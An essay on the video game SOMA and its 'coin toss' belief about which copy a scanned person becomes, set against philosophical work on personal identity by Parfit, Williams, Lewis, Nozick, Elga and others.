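# The SOMA coin toss: which copy you become when a mind is duplicated

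## Duplicated people in philosophy before the game

SOMA is a horror video game that the Swedish studio Frictional Games released in 2015. In the game, machines scan people's brains and start new minds from the scans. Some characters believe that a "coin toss" then decides whether the person in the scanner wakes as the copy or stays behind. Philosophers had been arguing over such cases for almost sixty years by then, and their arguments bear on whether there is anything for a toss to decide.

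A woman called Ada goes to bed on Monday and gets up on Tuesday with a cold. She is no longer exactly like the woman who went to bed, but she is still the same person. Philosophers call this numerical identity, and it can survive a great deal of change. Ada also remembers Monday's dinner, still means to make the phone call she planned over it, and is as impatient as ever. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) uses the term psychological continuity for the overlapping chain that forms when there are enough such links between each day and the next. Parfit counts the links as enough if there are at least half as many as hold over any day in nearly every actual life. The chain can reach back to years of which Ada remembers almost nothing. Now suppose that during the night a machine builds a second woman in the next room, with an exact copy of Ada's body and all her memories. On Tuesday two women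 are psychologically continuous with Monday's Ada, which is called branching, or fission. The two women are exactly alike, but if someone pinches one of them, the other feels nothing.

Anyone who believes in the coin toss assumes that Ada will be exactly one of these women and might have been the other.

### Two men with Guy Fawkes's memories

In "Personal Identity and Individuation" (1956-57), the English philosopher Bernard Williams argued against the idea, which goes back to John Locke in the seventeenth century, that a person goes wherever the memory of his past goes. Futility Closet's *Guy Incognito* (2011) reprints a passage in which a living man named Charles claims to remember the life of Guy Fawkes, the gunpowder plotter of 1605. Everything historians can check fits the record, and the rest is plausible and even explains things that had puzzled them. This still would not show that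 Fawkes has come back in Charles's body, because the same thing could happen at the same time to Charles's brother Robert. If both brothers were Fawkes, they would be the same person, which they plainly are not, and neither has a better claim than the other.

Thomas Reid had already objected in the eighteenth century that, on Locke's view, "two or twenty" beings might be one person. Williams also argued that Charles's relation to Fawkes is the same whether or not Robert shares his condition, so if it does not make him Fawkes when Robert is there, it does not do so when he is alone.

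An obvious way to repair the psychological account of identity is to say that psychological continuity makes for identity only if it does not branch. Williams rejected this. He held that whether some future person is me must depend only on how that person is related to me, not on what happens to others, and that something so important cannot depend on a trivial fact. In an example from Parfit, a machine uses a recording of a traveller to make a replica of him on Mars, and under the revised view the replica is the traveller. Later, scientists on Io, a moon of Jupiter, use the same recording to make another replica. The revised view implies that the traveller on Mars then ceases to exist and a new person begins in his body, though nobody around him notices anything.

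Williams preferred to base personal identity on the body. He admitted that a body might also split, as an amoeba does. But he replied that a full history of the body would reveal the split, whereas one could know everything about the link between Earth and Mars without learning about Io.

### The man left on Earth

Parfit begins with the version of the case in which nothing seems to go wrong. A traveller enters a cubicle on Earth and presses a green button. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell, and a radio signal carries the record to Mars in three minutes. A second machine there builds a brain and body just like his out of new matter. About an hour after the traveller presses the button, a man wakes on Mars. It seems to him that only a moment has passed, and he finds on his lip the cut from that morning's shave. Some readers of science fiction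 regard this as a fast way to travel, while others think the traveller has died and the man on Mars is somebody else.

Parfit calls the next part of the story the Branch-Line Case. After several years of such trips, the traveller presses the button and stays awake. He complains to the attendant that the machine is not working. The attendant replies that it is working, but that the new scanner records people without destroying them, and that if he waits an hour he can talk to himself on Mars. A man in a white coat then takes him aside and explains that the scanner damages the hearts of those it scans. He will be quite healthy on Mars, but on Earth he must expect his heart to fail within a few days. His replica, who knows this, tries to console him over a two-way screen. The replica loves the traveller's wife, will care for his children and will finish his book. The traveller finds this only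 a little consoling.

The ending of SOMA has almost the same structure. The scan leaves the original man alive in a place with no future, while a copy who remembers sitting down for the scan gets the life the original expected to have. In both stories, the man remembers being copied before and feeling that he had moved into the new body, which is much of the reason he expects to move again. The main difference is that the man in the game, unlike Parfit's, cannot talk to his replica.

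Parfit holds, and repeats in Parfit (1987), that the prospect facing the man on Earth is about as good as ordinary survival, although it is natural to think it nearly as bad as ordinary death. He compares it to the effect of certain real sleeping pills, which leave a person awake for an hour and then wipe out all memory of the second half of it. Nobody will remember what the person thinks in that half-hour, and if he solves a problem he must leave himself a letter. Yet he does not regard the end of the half-hour as his death. The man on Earth differs in that his life overlaps with his replica's, but an overlap of a few days seems to Parfit too short to matter much. He agrees that an overlap of forty years would matter.

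The comparison will not persuade people who believe that survival depends on the brain, because the man who took the pill wakes with the brain he went to sleep with. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel held such a view, and thought that a replica's survival would not be as good as his own. Parfit himself calls the Branch-Line Case one of those in which his position is hardest to believe. Before pressing the button, the man in that case can look forward to forty years on Mars. Afterwards he has to direct his concern back to the moment of the scan and then forward along the other line. Parfit thinks the difficulty of doing this is a fact about human psychology, not evidence against his view. He may be right about what the man should care about, but the man still cannot expect to experience anything that happens on Mars.

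### One brain, two people

In the Branch-Line Case, one of the two men has the old body, which gives him a claim that the other lacks. Neither man has the old body in Division. David Wiggins devised the operation in 1967, as Parfit acknowledged in an earlier paper, *Personal Identity*. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit builds up to the case in steps. A man would survive if surgeons moved his whole brain into the body of his identical twin. People have survived losing half their brain, so he would also survive if surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other. In the final step, the man is one of triplets. His body and his brothers' brains are fatally injured, and surgeons put one half of his brain into each brother. Parfit assumes that each half can do the work of the whole. Two men wake, both with the original man's character and both seeming to remember his life.

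Parfit argues against saying that the man has died, since either half of his brain alone would have saved him: "How could a double success be a failure?" He also thinks that saying the man is now both survivors stretches the idea of a person too far. On one version of that answer, the two are a single person, who would be playing against himself if they met years later as strangers and played tennis. On the other, the two make up a third person, who has no thoughts of his own and would be fighting on both sides if they fought a duel.

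That leaves the possibility that he is one of the two and not the other, which is what the believer in the coin toss needs. The halves are alike, and nothing about the brains, bodies or memories could make him one man rather than the other. Parfit sees one way it could happen. If each person were a Cartesian Ego, an indivisible self existing apart from brain and experiences, that self might wake in one of the two bodies at random, as particles are said to behave in physics. This is the coin toss, described thirty-one years before the game. It requires a kind of self that Parfit finds no evidence for and a good deal of evidence against. Even if such a self existed, nobody could learn which body it had woken in, because both men would believe that they had survived and the one who was right would have no better grounds for believing it.

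Parfit argues that without such selves, "which one will I be?" is an empty question. Someone who knows how the members of the French Socialist Party regrouped after it split in 1881 may have nothing left to discover by asking which new party was the old one. If the outcome must be described, the best description is that the man is neither of the two, since he cannot be both and choosing one would be arbitrary.

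So identity is lost. What Parfit denies is that this is much of a loss. He writes R for psychological continuity and connectedness (the single links of memory, intention and character) and U for the fact that R holds to only one future person. Personal identity is then R plus U:

PI = R + U

The man's relation to each survivor is the same as it would have been if the other transplant had failed, and that would have counted as survival. R is fully preserved. Only U is missing, and U depends on whether somebody else exists, so most of the value of survival must lie in R. Parfit says that to treat division as death is "to confuse two with zero". He compares it to refusing a drug that doubles one's lifespan, except that in division the extra years run at the same time. Division has real drawbacks, for instance that both men will want to write the same book and live with the same woman, but these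 arise because there are two of them.

### Two people all along

David Lewis, another American philosopher, had tried in 1976 to avoid this choice between identity and continuity. On his account, a person is made up of short-lived stages spread out in time, much as a road is made up of stretches. Two people can share stages before a division, just as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. There were therefore already two men in the scanner, and neither of them ends when they part. We speak of one man beforehand only because we cannot yet tell them apart.

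Parfit replied in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* that the wrong person survives. Suppose that one of the two dies soon after the division and the other lives for many years. On Lewis's account, the short-lived man had what matters in survival because his stages before the split are continuous with stages far in the future, but those later stages belong to the other man. Parfit also found it odd to count an ordinary person as two merely because of what will happen later, as though East and West Germany had already been different nations before 1945.

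Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, answered the charge about the wrong person by asking what the short-lived man could have wanted. Before the split the two men share every thought, and a single thought cannot be a selfish wish on behalf of each of them, so the word "me" in it picks out neither. They can share a plural wish, "let us survive", which may mean that at least one of them should survive or that both should. Lewis holds that the weaker wish, for at least one to survive, is the one that counts, because otherwise even the man who lives on for years would lack what he wanted. He adds an example from Justin Leiber's novel *Beyond Rejection*, in which people have their minds recorded from time to time, and after a fatal accident the latest recording is put into the blank brain of a new body. Anyone who would be content with that arrangement has the weaker wish.

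If Lewis is right, the scan does not determine which man anyone becomes, because each of the two men goes on being the man he always was. But neither can ask beforehand which of them he is, because the other would be asking the same question. This reply to Parfit is consistent, though it gives up much of what Lewis meant it to protect. The ordinary wish is that *I* survive, and Lewis has to say that for people about to split, this wish rests on a mistake and cannot come true.

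### The closest continuer

Robert Nozick's 1981 theory gives a much plainer answer for the scanned person. As Cooper (2008) describes it in *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses*, a later thing is the same as an earlier one if it is the earlier thing's closest continuer, is close enough, and has no rival that ties with it. Closeness is a weighted score over the kinds of continuity that matter for things of that sort. For a ship, these might be its material and its working structure, weighted equally. The two ships could then tie in the Ship of Theseus, where sailors replace a ship's planks one by one while somebody builds a second ship from the old planks. For a person, the score would cover body and psychology.

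In simple teletransportation the replica is the only candidate, so he is the traveller, provided that psychology counts for enough. In division the two survivors have equal claims, so the patient is neither of them. In the Branch-Line Case the man on Earth has the traveller's body as well as his memories, so he is the traveller. A person whose scanner leaves him unharmed can therefore know in advance that he will always be the one who stays. The answer is less firm if the original dies almost at once, because Nozick thought that very short overlaps should not count for much.

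Williams's complaint applies fully here too. Parfit imagines the two halves of a patient's brain being taken to different wings of a hospital, where one is successfully transplanted into Jack's body. The patient survives in Jack's body if someone drops the other half on the way, but not if both transplants succeed, even though everything in Jack's wing is the same in either case. *The Closest Continuer View Revisited* (Slors, 2004) defends Nozick while accepting that his theory is externalist, meaning that facts outside a person help to settle who he is. The theory is meant to solve a problem that no theory confined to internal facts can solve. Nozick compared personal identity to that of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers. Whether a few exiles who go on meeting are still the Circle may depend on whether more of the members are meeting elsewhere. Few people mind this in the case of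 a discussion group, but it is harder to accept that one's own survival could depend on what happens elsewhere.

Parfit also objected to Nozick's view of how much to care about one's closest continuer. Nozick would care equally about any closest continuer above a certain threshold of closeness, so replacing a few more cells could abruptly end his concern. Nozick replied that one may reasonably care about one's identity as if it were all-or-nothing while knowing that it is not. Parfit withdrew the objection. He still thought the attitude irrational as a response to the facts, but accepted that a person might have good practical reason to adopt it if it made life more satisfying.

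## What happens in SOMA and what its characters believe

Simon Jarrett works in a bookshop in Toronto. In April 2015 a car crash kills his friend and leaves Simon with permanent brain damage. David Munshi, a graduate student, offers to scan his brain and use the scan to look for a treatment. *Timeline of events in SOMA* (elaine_benes, 2015), a chronology pieced together from documents in the game, dates the scan to 2 May. Simon sits down in the scanner, and the screen fades to black. When the picture returns, he is in a derelict industrial building.

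The building is part of PATHOS-II, a research station on the floor of the Atlantic, and the year is 2104. A comet has destroyed all life on land. The WAU, the artificial intelligence that runs the station, has used Munshi's old scan to start a mind on a chip inside a dead crew member's body. Simon-1, the man in Toronto, is the source of this mind. ("Original" would be confusing, because later in the game the person in the scanner is himself a copy.) He got up after the scan and died about a month later, probably of his injuries. Simon-2, the copy, remembers his life up to the scan and nothing after it. The player sees Toronto through Simon-1's eyes and the station through Simon-2's.

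Simon-2 gets help from Catherine Chun, who is also a copy. The human Catherine, a scientist on the station, built the ARK, a satellite that carries a simulated world and scans of the crew to live in it. She died before she could launch it. Her copy wants to launch the ARK, but it lies too deep for Simon-2's body to withstand the pressure. At a site named Omicron, they prepare a deep-diving suit containing another body and an empty chip. Simon-2 sits down in a pilot seat, a chair for controlling machines remotely that doubles as a scanner, and Catherine copies him into the suit. The player's view moves to Simon-3, the copy in the suit, who soon hears Simon-2 speaking around the corner.

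In the exchange that Kotaku Australia transcribes, Simon-3 tells Catherine he had thought she would put his mind in another body, "like a brain transplant". She answers that it would not work that way. The player must then either end Simon-2's life or leave him in a station that is falling apart.

Simon-3 takes the ARK to the launch site and sits down in another pilot seat, and Catherine sends copies of them both aboard just before the launch. "I'm still here?" he asks. This time the player's view stays with Simon-3. He and Catherine quarrel until her chip burns out, and he is alone in the dark when the credits start. After the credits, Simon-4 wakes in a sunlit landscape on the ARK and finds Catherine's copy, and neither of them knows what happened on the sea floor after they were copied.

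Simon's mind is copied three times in SOMA, and each time the Simon who is scanned stays in the chair. The player's view moves to the copy the first two times. The third time, it stays with the Simon in the chair and moves to the copy on the ARK only after the credits.

### The crew's coin toss

Before Simon-2 woke, the human Catherine had scanned thirty people for the ARK, including herself, between July and September 2103. "The Coin Flip", one of the *SOMA Short Stories* on the game's official website, describes some of these sessions, which the game does not show. Many of the crew at first saw a scan as no more than "a fancy photograph", pleasant for the copy but useless to the person being scanned. Later a rumour spread that anyone who had a scan had a chance of waking up in the simulated world.

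Peter Strasky, a dispatcher, sits up after his scan, sees that he is still in the room and starts to cry. "I lost the coin toss," he says. Baxter Rogers, an engineer, asks whether he has drawn the short straw, then accuses Catherine of selling people a false salvation. She stammers that she never said that. Before her own scan, the technician Robin Bass tells Catherine, "It's the coin toss I'm nervous about," and Catherine replies, "I wish people wouldn't think of it like that." Bass whispers "please" over and over while the machine runs. When she finds that she has not moved either, Catherine tells her, "They all lose."

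Catherine can say this because she sees only the people who get up from the chair. Each scan also starts a mind on the ARK who remembers hoping to get there and finds that it has. Bass's copy would say that she had won. Whatever the odds, a scan differs from an ordinary coin toss because it produces both a person who seems to have won and one who seems to have lost.

Munshi, who made the first scan, would have told the crew that they could not become their copies. In "Good Bye Mr Munshi", another of the stories, he is a retired professor in his seventies, and a reporter asks him whether a scan could bring back his dead partner. Munshi thinks that a machine running Simon's scan might believe it was Simon, but that it would be "a new entity thinking he was Simon", because a human being is also a body in a certain time and place. The reporter then asks whether a copy that said it was happy might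 be good enough, and Munshi is surprised to find that he has no answer ready.

### Why Catherine says it in the end

When Simon-3 demands to know why he is still on the sea floor, Catherine's copy replies that she cannot keep explaining it if he will not listen. She says that his copy is on the ARK and that he "just didn't carry over". Then she uses the phrase that the human Catherine disliked: "You lost the coin toss. We both did." She adds that the same happened to Simon at Omicron and to the man who died in Toronto.

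Some players think Catherine is lying, or has been. A reader commenting on the Kotaku Australia article writes that she tricked Simon with the idea of a toss. Tampere University's *The Ending of SOMA*, an essay in a student magazine, makes the milder charge that she knows the belief is false and uses it to keep Simon working towards the launch. She had a motive, since she was a mind on a chip and could not carry the satellite herself. But by the time she speaks these lines, the ARK has gone and she has nothing left to gain from him. She had also told him plainly at Omicron that the other Simon was still in the seat. At most, she can fairly be blamed for seeing that he had not understood and hurrying him along anyway.

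She may also mean it kindly. Losing a toss is nobody's fault, and "we both did" puts her in the same position as him. But she has just told him off for not listening, which makes the line harder to hear as comfort.

Catherine is most likely using the crew's expression as shorthand. In "The Coin Flip", Strasky warns the human Catherine against blaming "the WAU" for everything that has gone wrong on the station, because some people take the phrase literally and others do not: "It's hard to know what people actually mean." The same problem applies to the coin toss. Catherine's list of losers supports this reading, since it includes every Simon who ever sat in the chair. By losing, she just means being the source. Dowlphwin (2022), a player writing on the Steam forum, objects that the wording is still misleading because it suggests that Simon had a roughly even chance of transferring. That is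 a fair complaint, and Simon is likely to take the wording literally.

### Sarang's way round the toss

Mark Sarang, an intelligence analyst on the station, thought people did not have to leave the outcome to chance. He told Catherine in an interview that "we can go on living through the reality of continuity". "The Coin Flip" sets out his reasoning. At the moment of copying, the source and the copy are one self, not two similar ones. They then begin to diverge, and after enough time they are two different people. If the source dies before that happens, the self can continue only as the copy, and the person will wake up on the ARK.

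*The coin toss revisited*, a forum thread by GhylTarvoke (2017), quotes Sarang's argument from the game. The human body has up to 75 trillion cells. Some live for days and others for years, and new ones replace them, yet nobody thinks we lose our persona in the process. Sarang infers that if a person can survive a change of material, it should not matter that the ARK is made of something else.

Three days after the interview, Sarang had his scan and took his own life. In *Death of Sarang*, a case file on the game's official website, witnesses report that he had argued for death as a "way out", and many of them admit that there was "a certain logic to his reasoning". The project stopped for seventeen days, according to the fan-written SOMA Wiki. In the weeks that followed, six more people, including Bass, died by suicide after their scans. After the last death, the head of security suspended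 the project indefinitely. In December, Catherine and a small team still took the ARK towards the launch site, and scanned more people at the stations on the way.

Calixto (2024) writes in *It's Always Heads* that Sarang offered his followers a 50/50 chance of waking on the ARK, but in "The Coin Flip" they believe that dying will make them certain of getting there.

GhylTarvoke's thread begins with a puzzle that isolates the reasoning. To get into heaven, you must enter a round room with two chambers, A and B. You walk into A, the room spins, and a perfect copy of you appears in B. In one version, the person in B dies and the person in A walks out into heaven. In the other, the person in A dies and the person in B walks out. The two versions look the same to anyone who sees only who enters and who leaves, since one person goes in and one exactly like him comes out. Another player, Abion47,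 would enter the first room but never the second, on the grounds that "same" and "identical" mean different things.

GhylTarvoke agrees, but finds the answer awkward. Someone who refuses the second room should also refuse a transporter that takes him apart and rebuilds him elsewhere from new atoms, though he might accept one that reuses the old atoms. Yet the body constantly replaces its atoms, so it is hard to see why keeping the same ones should matter so much. Abion47 replies that the body does this gradually, and that a scan on the station does not take anyone apart.

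The second half of this reply is stronger. When a new cell replaces a dead one, there is still only one body, and the old cells do not form a second living person. Sarang's comparison shows at most that a person can survive having their material replaced. It doesn't help with a case in which the original body is still alive in the chair.

Sarang's doctrine resembles Nozick's closest-continuer theory, under which the copy might also count as the same person if the source dies almost at once. But the theory is only about who counts as the same person, and it does not imply that a dying person's experience will continue elsewhere, which is what Sarang's followers expected.

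A player with the username Mudbill raises the decisive objection in the same thread. If a person had to die "shortly after the scan" to reach the ARK, the copy would already be living there before the person died. Catherine tells Strasky that the people inside are already helping her improve the simulated world, so the copies were awake while their sources were still alive on the station. Mudbill asks whose consciousness the copy has in the meantime, and what happens to it when the source's consciousness arrives. Nothing connects the two minds after the scan. Mudbill also points out that the Sarang on the ARK never killed himself. He would remember planning to do it, find that he had arrived without doing it, and conclude that it had been unnecessary.

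Sarang could reply that nothing needs to arrive, because the copy was the same self all along. But then the source's death achieves nothing for the copy, and whatever the source has thought and felt since the scan is lost.

Sarachim, a reader commenting on Young's *SOMA EP8*, gave the doctrine a more modest reading, in which nobody moves into the copy. On this reading, source and copy drift apart with every new experience, so someone who wants his authentic self to last must stop having experiences straight after the scan. This avoids Mudbill's objection but gives no better reason to die, because the copy matches the person who sat down in the chair whatever the source does afterwards.

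Parfit's formula for personal identity is PI = R + U. The psychological relation R holds between source and copy as soon as the scan is running, whether or not the source lives. The source's death can add only U, the absence of a second person. If Parfit was right that U matters little, the deaths were a waste, because the crew already had nearly everything Sarang promised them.

### Through Simon's eyes

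The reader who accuses Catherine of trickery also has an explanation for why the ending shocks people. The player's perspective moved to the diving suit, while Simon-2's consciousness stayed in the seat at Omicron. After two such moves, the player expects a third.

Calixto explains why the moves feel so natural. A film audience watches from outside and can recognise a cut as a decision, but a player is acting in the scene before and after the cut, so the player's experience continues even though the image has jumped. The first scan skips eighty-nine years without seeming to interrupt anything. At Omicron, the player walks round a corner and finds that somebody is in the body they were controlling a minute earlier.

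None of the four Simons has the separate self that, on Parfit's argument, a coin toss would need. The player is such a self, attached to one Simon at a time and moving from one to the next. But chance plays no part in these moves, because Frictional decided them in advance.

"A Beast Like Any Other", another of the official stories, works in a similar way on the page. The reader follows a technician, Gavin Finley, as he helps a colleague cross a factory full of dangerous robots. When they get back to the others, Gavin Finley is sitting among them. The man the reader has been following is a copy in a robot's body, and he is still insisting that he is the real Gavin when his colleagues shut him down. Frictional's PlayStation Blog post *The complex philosophical conundrums fueling PS4 sci-fi horror SOMA* (2015) compares this kind of mistake to anosognosia, a condition in which some stroke patients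 with a limp arm insist that they can move it and invent excuses when a doctor asks them to. That both arms work seems as obvious to them as it does to a healthy person. Simon-3 has the same kind of certainty that he has moved to a new body.

Critical Video Game Studies' *Othering Through Continuity* adds that players come to regard one of the two minds as real because they follow only that one. This is why the scene on the ARK feels like a visit to somebody else's life, although Simon-4 has as good a claim to Simon's past as Simon-3. The essay also raises the idea of swapping the ending and the scene after the credits. The player would then wake among the trees on the ARK, watch the credits and only afterwards see Simon-3 shouting in the dark. The copying would be the same, but most players would probably feel that they had made it, with some pity for Simon-3, much as they pitied Simon-2.

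### What the makers intended

Thomas Grip, the game's director, told Game Developer he had felt that "it should be possible to make a game about these various thought experiments", but found it extremely hard to work out how. He started from the premise of the first scan, in which a character has his brain scanned and ends up somewhere else. Choices such as what to do with Simon-2 do not change the plot. Grip included them because people tend to hurry past a disturbing thought, and having to choose makes them stop.

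In PC Gamer's *SOMA interview*, he named three main inspirations: Philip K. Dick, China Miéville and Greg Egan, an Australian novelist who has often written about copied minds. He admired them for starting with strange ideas and taking them as far as they will go. In *SOMA and the evolution of survival horror in videogames*, he also gave Mullen (2015) a list of philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, David Chalmers, Thomas Metzinger and John Searle, and said that subjects like personal identity were "what the whole game is about".

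Grip (2016) discussed the design in detail in *SOMA - Crafting Existential Dread*, a talk at the Game Developers Conference. According to Video Highlight's *SOMA*, a machine-written summary whose wording may not be his, Grip said there was no real way to win the coin flip. Some players had expected a twist and were disappointed not to get one, while the ending surprised others. He wanted to show both endings so that players would understand that two conscious beings now existed, and the team tried several ways of doing this before putting the credits between the two endings. According to the summary, Grip also had Simon-2 see his own body in a mirror before the copying at Omicron, so that players who later met that body would not be preoccupied with what it looked like.

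Ian Thomas, who worked on the game's scripting and level design, described a related method in Frictional Games' *Q&A with Frictional writer Ian Thomas*. The team tried to merge player and character, and often cut lines in which a character might contradict what the player was feeling. On moral questions, Thomas said, "you should ask the question instead of giving the answer". The game does answer the question of how copying works, since Catherine correctly explains what a scan does and the plot confirms her explanation every time. But the studio left open what a copy should make of being one. The SOMA Wiki reproduces a survey, never tallied by Frictional, that asks people on the ARK how they perceive their new existence. They can call it "a direct continuation of my previous self", a new chapter, a rebirth, or something that has nothing to do with who they were before.

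## Whether there is a coin toss at all

Soon after the game came out, norwegianboyee (2015) posted a small grid in *Brain scan question*, a thread on Frictional's forum. It showed whether Simon stayed in his body or changed bodies at each of his three scans. "What decided who you continue to play as?" the player asked. The player also asked how a coin toss would work, if Catherine was right that there was one.

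Another player, Romulator, answered that the script determined the outcome, since a player left in Simon-2's body at Omicron could go no further. That explains which body the player controls, but not what a man about to be scanned should expect. Kotaku Australia gave Simon a 50/50 chance of being the one who gets to keep going. A player called cantremember thought that in real life he would always lose, because he is the original. Others have since argued that he will be both, or that there is nothing for him to be uncertain about.

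### The source, always

Abion47 pointed out that neither version of the spinning-room puzzle, which GhylTarvoke calls the Room of Mystery, contains a coin toss, because the rules fix in advance which chamber is fatal. A toss would require the victim to be chosen at random. A scan involves no random selection either. Like a photocopier, the scanner leaves the original in place and produces a copy. It doesn't remove Simon's consciousness from his body and randomly assign it to one of the two bodies.

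This answer is right about everyone who gets up from the chair, but the copy who wakes elsewhere also remembers giving it. Had Simon-2 sat down at Omicron certain that he would stay in the seat, Simon-3 would have woken in the diving suit remembering that certainty and finding it false. Abion47 could reply that Simon-3 never made the prediction and only seems to remember making it. By the same reasoning, though, Simon-2 never lived in Toronto, and at Omicron he is only a few days old and remembers somebody else's childhood. Anyone who bases identity on the body, as Williams did, can accept this, but Parfit and his critics were arguing about whether the body matters more than memory and character.

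### Either, with even odds

Someone can believe in even odds without believing that a random process decides which copy they become. In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) imagines a person who runs as a computer program. Somebody stops the program, copies it and starts both versions, one of which will see red and the other green. Nothing random happens, but the person knows that one future self will see each colour and has no reason to favour either, so it seems that he should expect to see red with a probability of 50%.

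Yudkowsky's own objection is that anyone who can make copies could then manipulate the odds. Suppose a man buys a lottery ticket with one chance in a billion. If he wins, his computer will make a trillion copies of him, let them experience winning for ten seconds, and merge them back into one. If every copy counts equally, winning outweighs losing by about a thousand to one, even allowing for the odds of the draw, so he should expect to see himself win though he has done nothing to the lottery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that the man should expect to find after five seconds that he has won, and after fifteen that he has lost. But anyone who has won at five seconds will still have won at fifteen, so these expectations break the ordinary rules of probability. Yudkowsky was reluctant to accept either result.

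In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai imagines that someone is going to torture you in an hour. Should you spend the hour making copies of yourself who will escape, so that you are less likely to be the one who suffers? Counting copies equally suggests that you should, even though one person will still be tortured just as badly.

SOMA has no merging, but its three scans already cause difficulties. Suppose the man in Toronto knew about all of them and asked how likely he was to end up as Simon-4. If each scan is a fair toss, he has to win three times in a row:

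1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8

If he counts the four Simons and treats them as equally likely, the probability is 1/4. If he stays with his original body, it is 0, because that body gets up and goes home.

| Rule | Simon-1 | Simon-2 | Simon-3 | Simon-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fair toss at each scan | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Equal shares | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Follow the body | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

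Nothing in the copying process determines which of these rules applies. Tossing at each scan makes the man four times as likely to end up as Simon-1 as to end up as Simon-4, only because of the order in which the copies were made. If every copy gets an equal share, the WAU could reduce his chance of reaching the ARK decades after his death by starting more copies of the old scan. In *Quantum Immortality* (2024), Miller and Turchin describe the same conflict with larger numbers. Someone who makes ten copies of himself at once has a 1 in 10 chance of being any particular copy, if the source isn't counted. If he makes each copy from the one before, his chance of being the last is 1 in 1,024. They trace the difference to whether identity depends on the path to a copy or only on the final state.

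Tossing a real coin many times could settle such a disagreement, but repeating the scans would only produce more Simons of every kind, each truthfully reporting where he had woken.

### Both

In a 2018 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Jenelle Salisbury, then a graduate student in philosophy, described playing the game. Just before the launch, she realised that the game might leave her on the sea floor. She tried to calm herself with the thought that the Simon in the suit and the Simon on the ARK were both her: "it isn't a coin toss, they are equally me pre-scan". On this view, Simon-3 has reason both to dread staying and to look forward to leaving.

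A case with one successor makes the view easier to accept. Suppose a machine takes Ada apart and builds an exact replica of her in a windowless room just like the one she left. Until somebody opens the door, nothing in her brain depends on whether the machine moved her or did nothing. If walking through a doorway does not worry her, it is hard to say what she loses by using the machine. Now suppose it builds two replicas. Neither has anything the other lacks, so Ada should expect to be each of them, just as she expects to be the woman who gets up tomorrow.

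One might object that a person's history may help determine which person they are, just as a painting's history makes even a perfect forgery a forgery. But the objector has to explain how history could affect what Ada experiences when it makes no difference to her brain.

A more serious problem is that it is unclear what "expect both" means. One woman will see one room, another will see the other, and both will remember being Ada, but neither will see both rooms at once. Everyone in the dispute already accepts this, and it doesn't answer Ada's question about which room she will see.

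Many people nevertheless say that the original person survives as both copies. Weaver and Turri (2018), in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, told a hundred Americans about Derek, who steps into a teleporter on Earth. In one version, a man steps out on Venus and hugs Derek's wife. In the other, a second man also steps out on Mars and hugs Derek's mother. Of those who read about two arrivals, 70% said that Derek had hugged both women, though only 56% placed him on both planets when asked where he was. In five further experiments, between 70% and 80% chose the answer that put Derek in two places. These included cases where surgeons put half his brain into each of two new bodies, where the two men stayed apart for a week, and where one gained five pounds while the other lost five.

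But in all these stories, nobody is left behind on Earth. De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, tested a case closer to SOMA. They asked people to imagine that scientists had made a perfect copy of them and that the original was still alive. Of those who read a neutral description, 87% said that they would be the original and 13% said both. Other participants read a description of waking as the copy, feeling that they had switched bodies and looking back at the one they had just left. Across the versions in which the original lived or died, reading this description raised the share who said they would be the copy from 6% to 33%. SOMA gives its players much the same experience at Omicron, so it is not surprising that many of them expected to move again.

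De Freitas and Rips also doubt that people who answer "both" can imagine being two people. They asked participants to imagine arriving at two houses and to picture experiencing both. Only 26% reported two separate consciousnesses. The rest pictured a single one that watched a split screen, flipped between the houses or saw one scene laid over the other. Yet most participants agreed that they would be in both places. Such surveys cannot show what would happen to a duplicated person, but they suggest that people can say "both" while still imagining a single viewer. The question of where that viewer will go arises because people imagine only one.

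### Nothing to be uncertain about

Unlike someone about to toss a coin, a well-informed Simon-3 could know before the launch everything that was going to happen. One man would be sitting on the sea floor, another would wake on the ARK, and both would remember pressing the button. If he still asked which of them he would be, it is hard to say what further fact he could be missing. Parfit called such questions empty, and his case here is strong, because a further fact would require something like a separate self, for which he found no evidence.

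Even so, Yudkowsky writes that he cannot let go of the question "What will I see happen next?" He is discussing a broader view, on which nothing connects people to their own future experiences, even those of the next morning. If he really believed this, he says, he could jump off a cliff knowing that somebody else would hit the ground.

One can avoid that conclusion by saying that the question has an answer whenever there is only one successor. But then whether Simon can look forward to anything depends on whether a second machine is working, and Williams had complained about this very kind of dependence. Calling the question empty also has a practical problem, because it would not have told Robin Bass what to hope for. A commenter on *The I-Less Eye* (2010) observes that people express much of what they want in terms of future experience, and that they can't do this when no single future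 person is the one they mean.

### Waking in a closed room

Before the scan, a man knows who he is and asks what will become of him, but afterwards he and his copy can each ask whether he is the original or the copy. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga (2004) argues that this later question can be answered with an exact probability. In his example, a man named Al goes to sleep knowing that researchers will copy him overnight and put the copy in an identical room. In the morning, Al and the copy wake in states that they cannot tell apart, and Elga concludes that each should assign a probability of 1/2 to being the copy.

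His argument adds a coin that has no effect on the copying and lands heads 10% of the time. A man who wakes should give heads 10%, since he has learnt nothing about the coin. He should still give it 10% if he finds out that he is Al. And he should still give it 10% if he finds out that he is *either* Al after heads *or* the copy after tails. Only one set of figures satisfies all three conditions:

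| | Al | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% |

Each column adds up to 50%.

Elga defends the third condition with a variant in which a coin toss determines who wakes. Al wakes if the coin lands heads, his copy wakes if it lands tails, and the other man goes into a coma. Whoever wakes has Al's memories, but they give him no reason to say "I made it" and conclude that the coin landed heads, because he knew in advance that somebody would wake with those memories either way.

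In *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) reply that this is circular, because the step is justified only for someone who already treats the two men as equally likely. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects that such principles confuse uncertainty (having no idea which man you are) with risk (knowing that the chances are even). These objections cast doubt on whether Al is obliged to say exactly 1/2. It would still be a reasonable answer in a room with no clues, and it is hard to think of a better one.

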